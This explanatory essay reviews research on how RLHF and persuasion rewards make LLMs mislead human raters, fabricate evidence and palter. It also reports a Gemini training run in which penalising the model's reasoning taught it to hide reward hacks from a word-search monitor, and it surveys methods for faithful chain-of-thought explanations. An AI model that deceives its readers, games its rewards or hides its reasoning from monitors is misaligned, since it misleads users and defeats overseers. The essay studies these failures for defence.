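In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare an LLM's outputs, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then train the LLM to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an LLM's output was correct. After RLHF, the LLM was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for questions about stories and by 18.3% for computer programs.

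Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this result to bugs in the training setup. In the story task, the reward model never received the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The LLM received a shortened story, and in almost 90% of cases the missing part contained information it needed. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer LLM and had it reason before answering, the LLM's accuracy rose above 70% during training. They corrected only one of the experiments and didn't repeat the tests with people.

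Wen and colleagues replied that they hid the story deliberately, because human raters often lack time to read long sources. Both sides may be partly right, since the original experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general but does represent raters who can't check what they read. Many people who rate explanations can't check them, including the laypeople in the study by Feustel and colleagues who missed the reversed SHAP values.

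*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about marketplaces, the LLM used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to create a false impression). On a second benchmark, about political neutrality, these increased by 4% to 10%. Claim precision would not detect paltering, since each statement is true.

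A newer experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), rewarded persuasion directly, without human raters. It used records of trials at London's Old Bailey court. A small LLM acted as prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger LLM acted as juror and, after each of three arguments, stated the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

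When the juror started at 10%, training Qwen3-4B increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points. Claims with no basis in the evidence went from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also invented more when tested on selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't trained for.

The reward didn't require dishonesty, but it didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. Logical arguments, false information and misrepresentation were all associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. As training continued, the prosecutors became worse at recognising fabricated claims when asked about them, so some of the fabrication may have been error rather than deceit. The exact counts of fabrications are less certain because the same model acted as juror and did the counting, and the experiment doesn't show how human jurors would have reacted.

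Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable strategies, some training on honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest strategies. Training the prosecutor to detect fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to a model's written reasoning. A *reward hack* is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

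According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On that assumption, most of the 61% drop came from a change in vocabulary. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

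This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the hacking-related words stayed about as frequent, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has had similar accidents, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post warns that later models could inherit obscured reasoning if their training starts with chains of thought from the affected models.

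### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

A model can satisfy a penalty on suspicious words by leaving them out. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a reward that omission tends to lower, because it depends on whether the reasoning helps to predict the model's behaviour. Their method, counterfactual simulation training (CST), works as follows:

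1. The model answers a question and a changed version of it, reasoning in writing each time.
2. Another LLM, the simulator, reads the first question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

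In one set of experiments, the first question contained a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and the changed version left it out. The model could go on following such cues as long as its reasoning disclosed their influence. Hase and Potts scored the reasoning by how well it let a monitor detect that influence:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

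A model can't do well on this score by never mentioning cues, which gets 0 for the first share, or by always attributing its answers to them, which gets 0 for the second.

Across four datasets, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On one of them, the monitor detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed and justified its answer by moral standards. Its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not its influence on the answer. After training, the model reasoned that eating the doughnut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to her perspective, and then agreed with her.

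In the other experiments, an LLM wrote varied questions related to the original, and simulator accuracy rose by only about two points. Hase and Potts also had the simulator predict from the first answer alone. On two of the four datasets, a rise in this answer-only accuracy accounted for the improvement, so the model had become more predictable without giving better explanations. On the other two, the reasoning's contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On a fifth dataset, a test of general knowledge, simulatability didn't improve.

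The main drawback was that the model's answers became one or two percentage points less accurate. Hase and Potts expect developers could avoid this by also rewarding correct answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward, without rewriting, took about five times as long and lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words. Rewriting left the length almost unchanged and worked better on cues the model hadn't seen in training, with a G-mean of 81% compared with about 67%.

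The gains also carried over to other datasets. When Hase and Potts trained a smaller model on one set of questions, its G-mean rose by 28 to 47 points on three others. But training hardly helped with cues that argue against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The gains also did not transfer between cues and the more varied questions. The model seems to have learned to disclose certain kinds of influence rather than to explain itself faithfully in general.

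### Explaining film recommendations

In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) trained LLMs for three properties at once. The LLMs explain a program's film recommendations. Other software finds a set of films whose removal from a user's history would push the top recommendation out of the top five. The set often contains ten to twenty films, so an LLM summarises it in a phrase such as "Because you watched comedy and drama films from 1990s".

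Correctness is how well the phrase fits the films in that set. "Because you watched films" would fit all of them, so the researchers also measured informativeness:

informativeness = fit with the films that mattered − fit with the rest of the user's history

LLM judges scored explanations on these two properties and on linguistic quality. The researchers trained three small LLMs to prefer the higher-scoring of two explanations. For the final test, they replaced the judges with separate classifiers trained on human labels. The table averages the published results over 21 combinations of LLM and film-selection method.

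| Property | Before training | After training | Combinations that rose | Combinations that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.43 | 20 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 0.13 | 0.15 | 16 | 1 |
| Linguistic quality | 0.79 | 0.75 | 6 | 13 |

Correctness therefore also rose under a different measure, though the language got somewhat worse. But informativeness rose only about a third as much as correctness, so the explanations also came to fit the irrelevant films better. About two-thirds of the gain in correctness seems to come from broader descriptions. For example, the LLM judge scored "drama films from 1960s to 1990s" at 0.83 for correctness, while the classifier scored it at 0.50.

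The classifiers were not entirely independent of the training, because the researchers used them on other users' data to choose the final version of each model. The researchers didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone understand or change their recommendations.

### Keeping a score useful during training

A developer can track a second metric outside the reward and stop training when the rewarded score keeps rising but the second one falls. The second metric needs different weaknesses from the first. Another LLM judge may reward the same fluent errors, whereas recall shows when an explanation has raised its precision by saying less. Testing an observer who sees only the answers can show that a gain in simulatability doesn't come from the explanations. If readers accept fewer right answers, this can show that the explanations make them doubt right and wrong answers alike. For ratings,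 the developer can check whether readers also approve of explanations for wrong answers.

Using the second metric to choose a model also optimizes for that metric, though less strongly than training on it does. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score almost 4 points above its true level by luck alone. The developer therefore needs another test that nobody uses until the choice is final.

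The counterfactuals used for testing should also be new to the model. If developers reuse the same questions, a model can learn what to disclose only on those questions. It is safer to write the test questions after training ends and to include kinds of change absent from training. Hase and Potts found a small effect on cues against an option, which they would have missed if they had tested only cues in favour of one.

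Trials with people should be repeated after training, because training can make a score stop predicting how explanations affect readers. A trial from before training shows only that the score predicted the effect of the old explanations. A new trial can randomly assign readers to explanations from before or after training. It should include plenty of wrong answers, because a more persuasive model does harm by convincing readers that wrong answers are right. Some readers should have the sources and time to check the explanations, and others should work under normal conditions. The results shouldn't become part of the reward, because the next trial would then need another independent measure.

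Regular trials can be small if their purpose is to catch serious harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 70%, a trial needs about 93 independent judgements per group. If a trial of that size finds no difference, there could still be a modest increase in misplaced trust.
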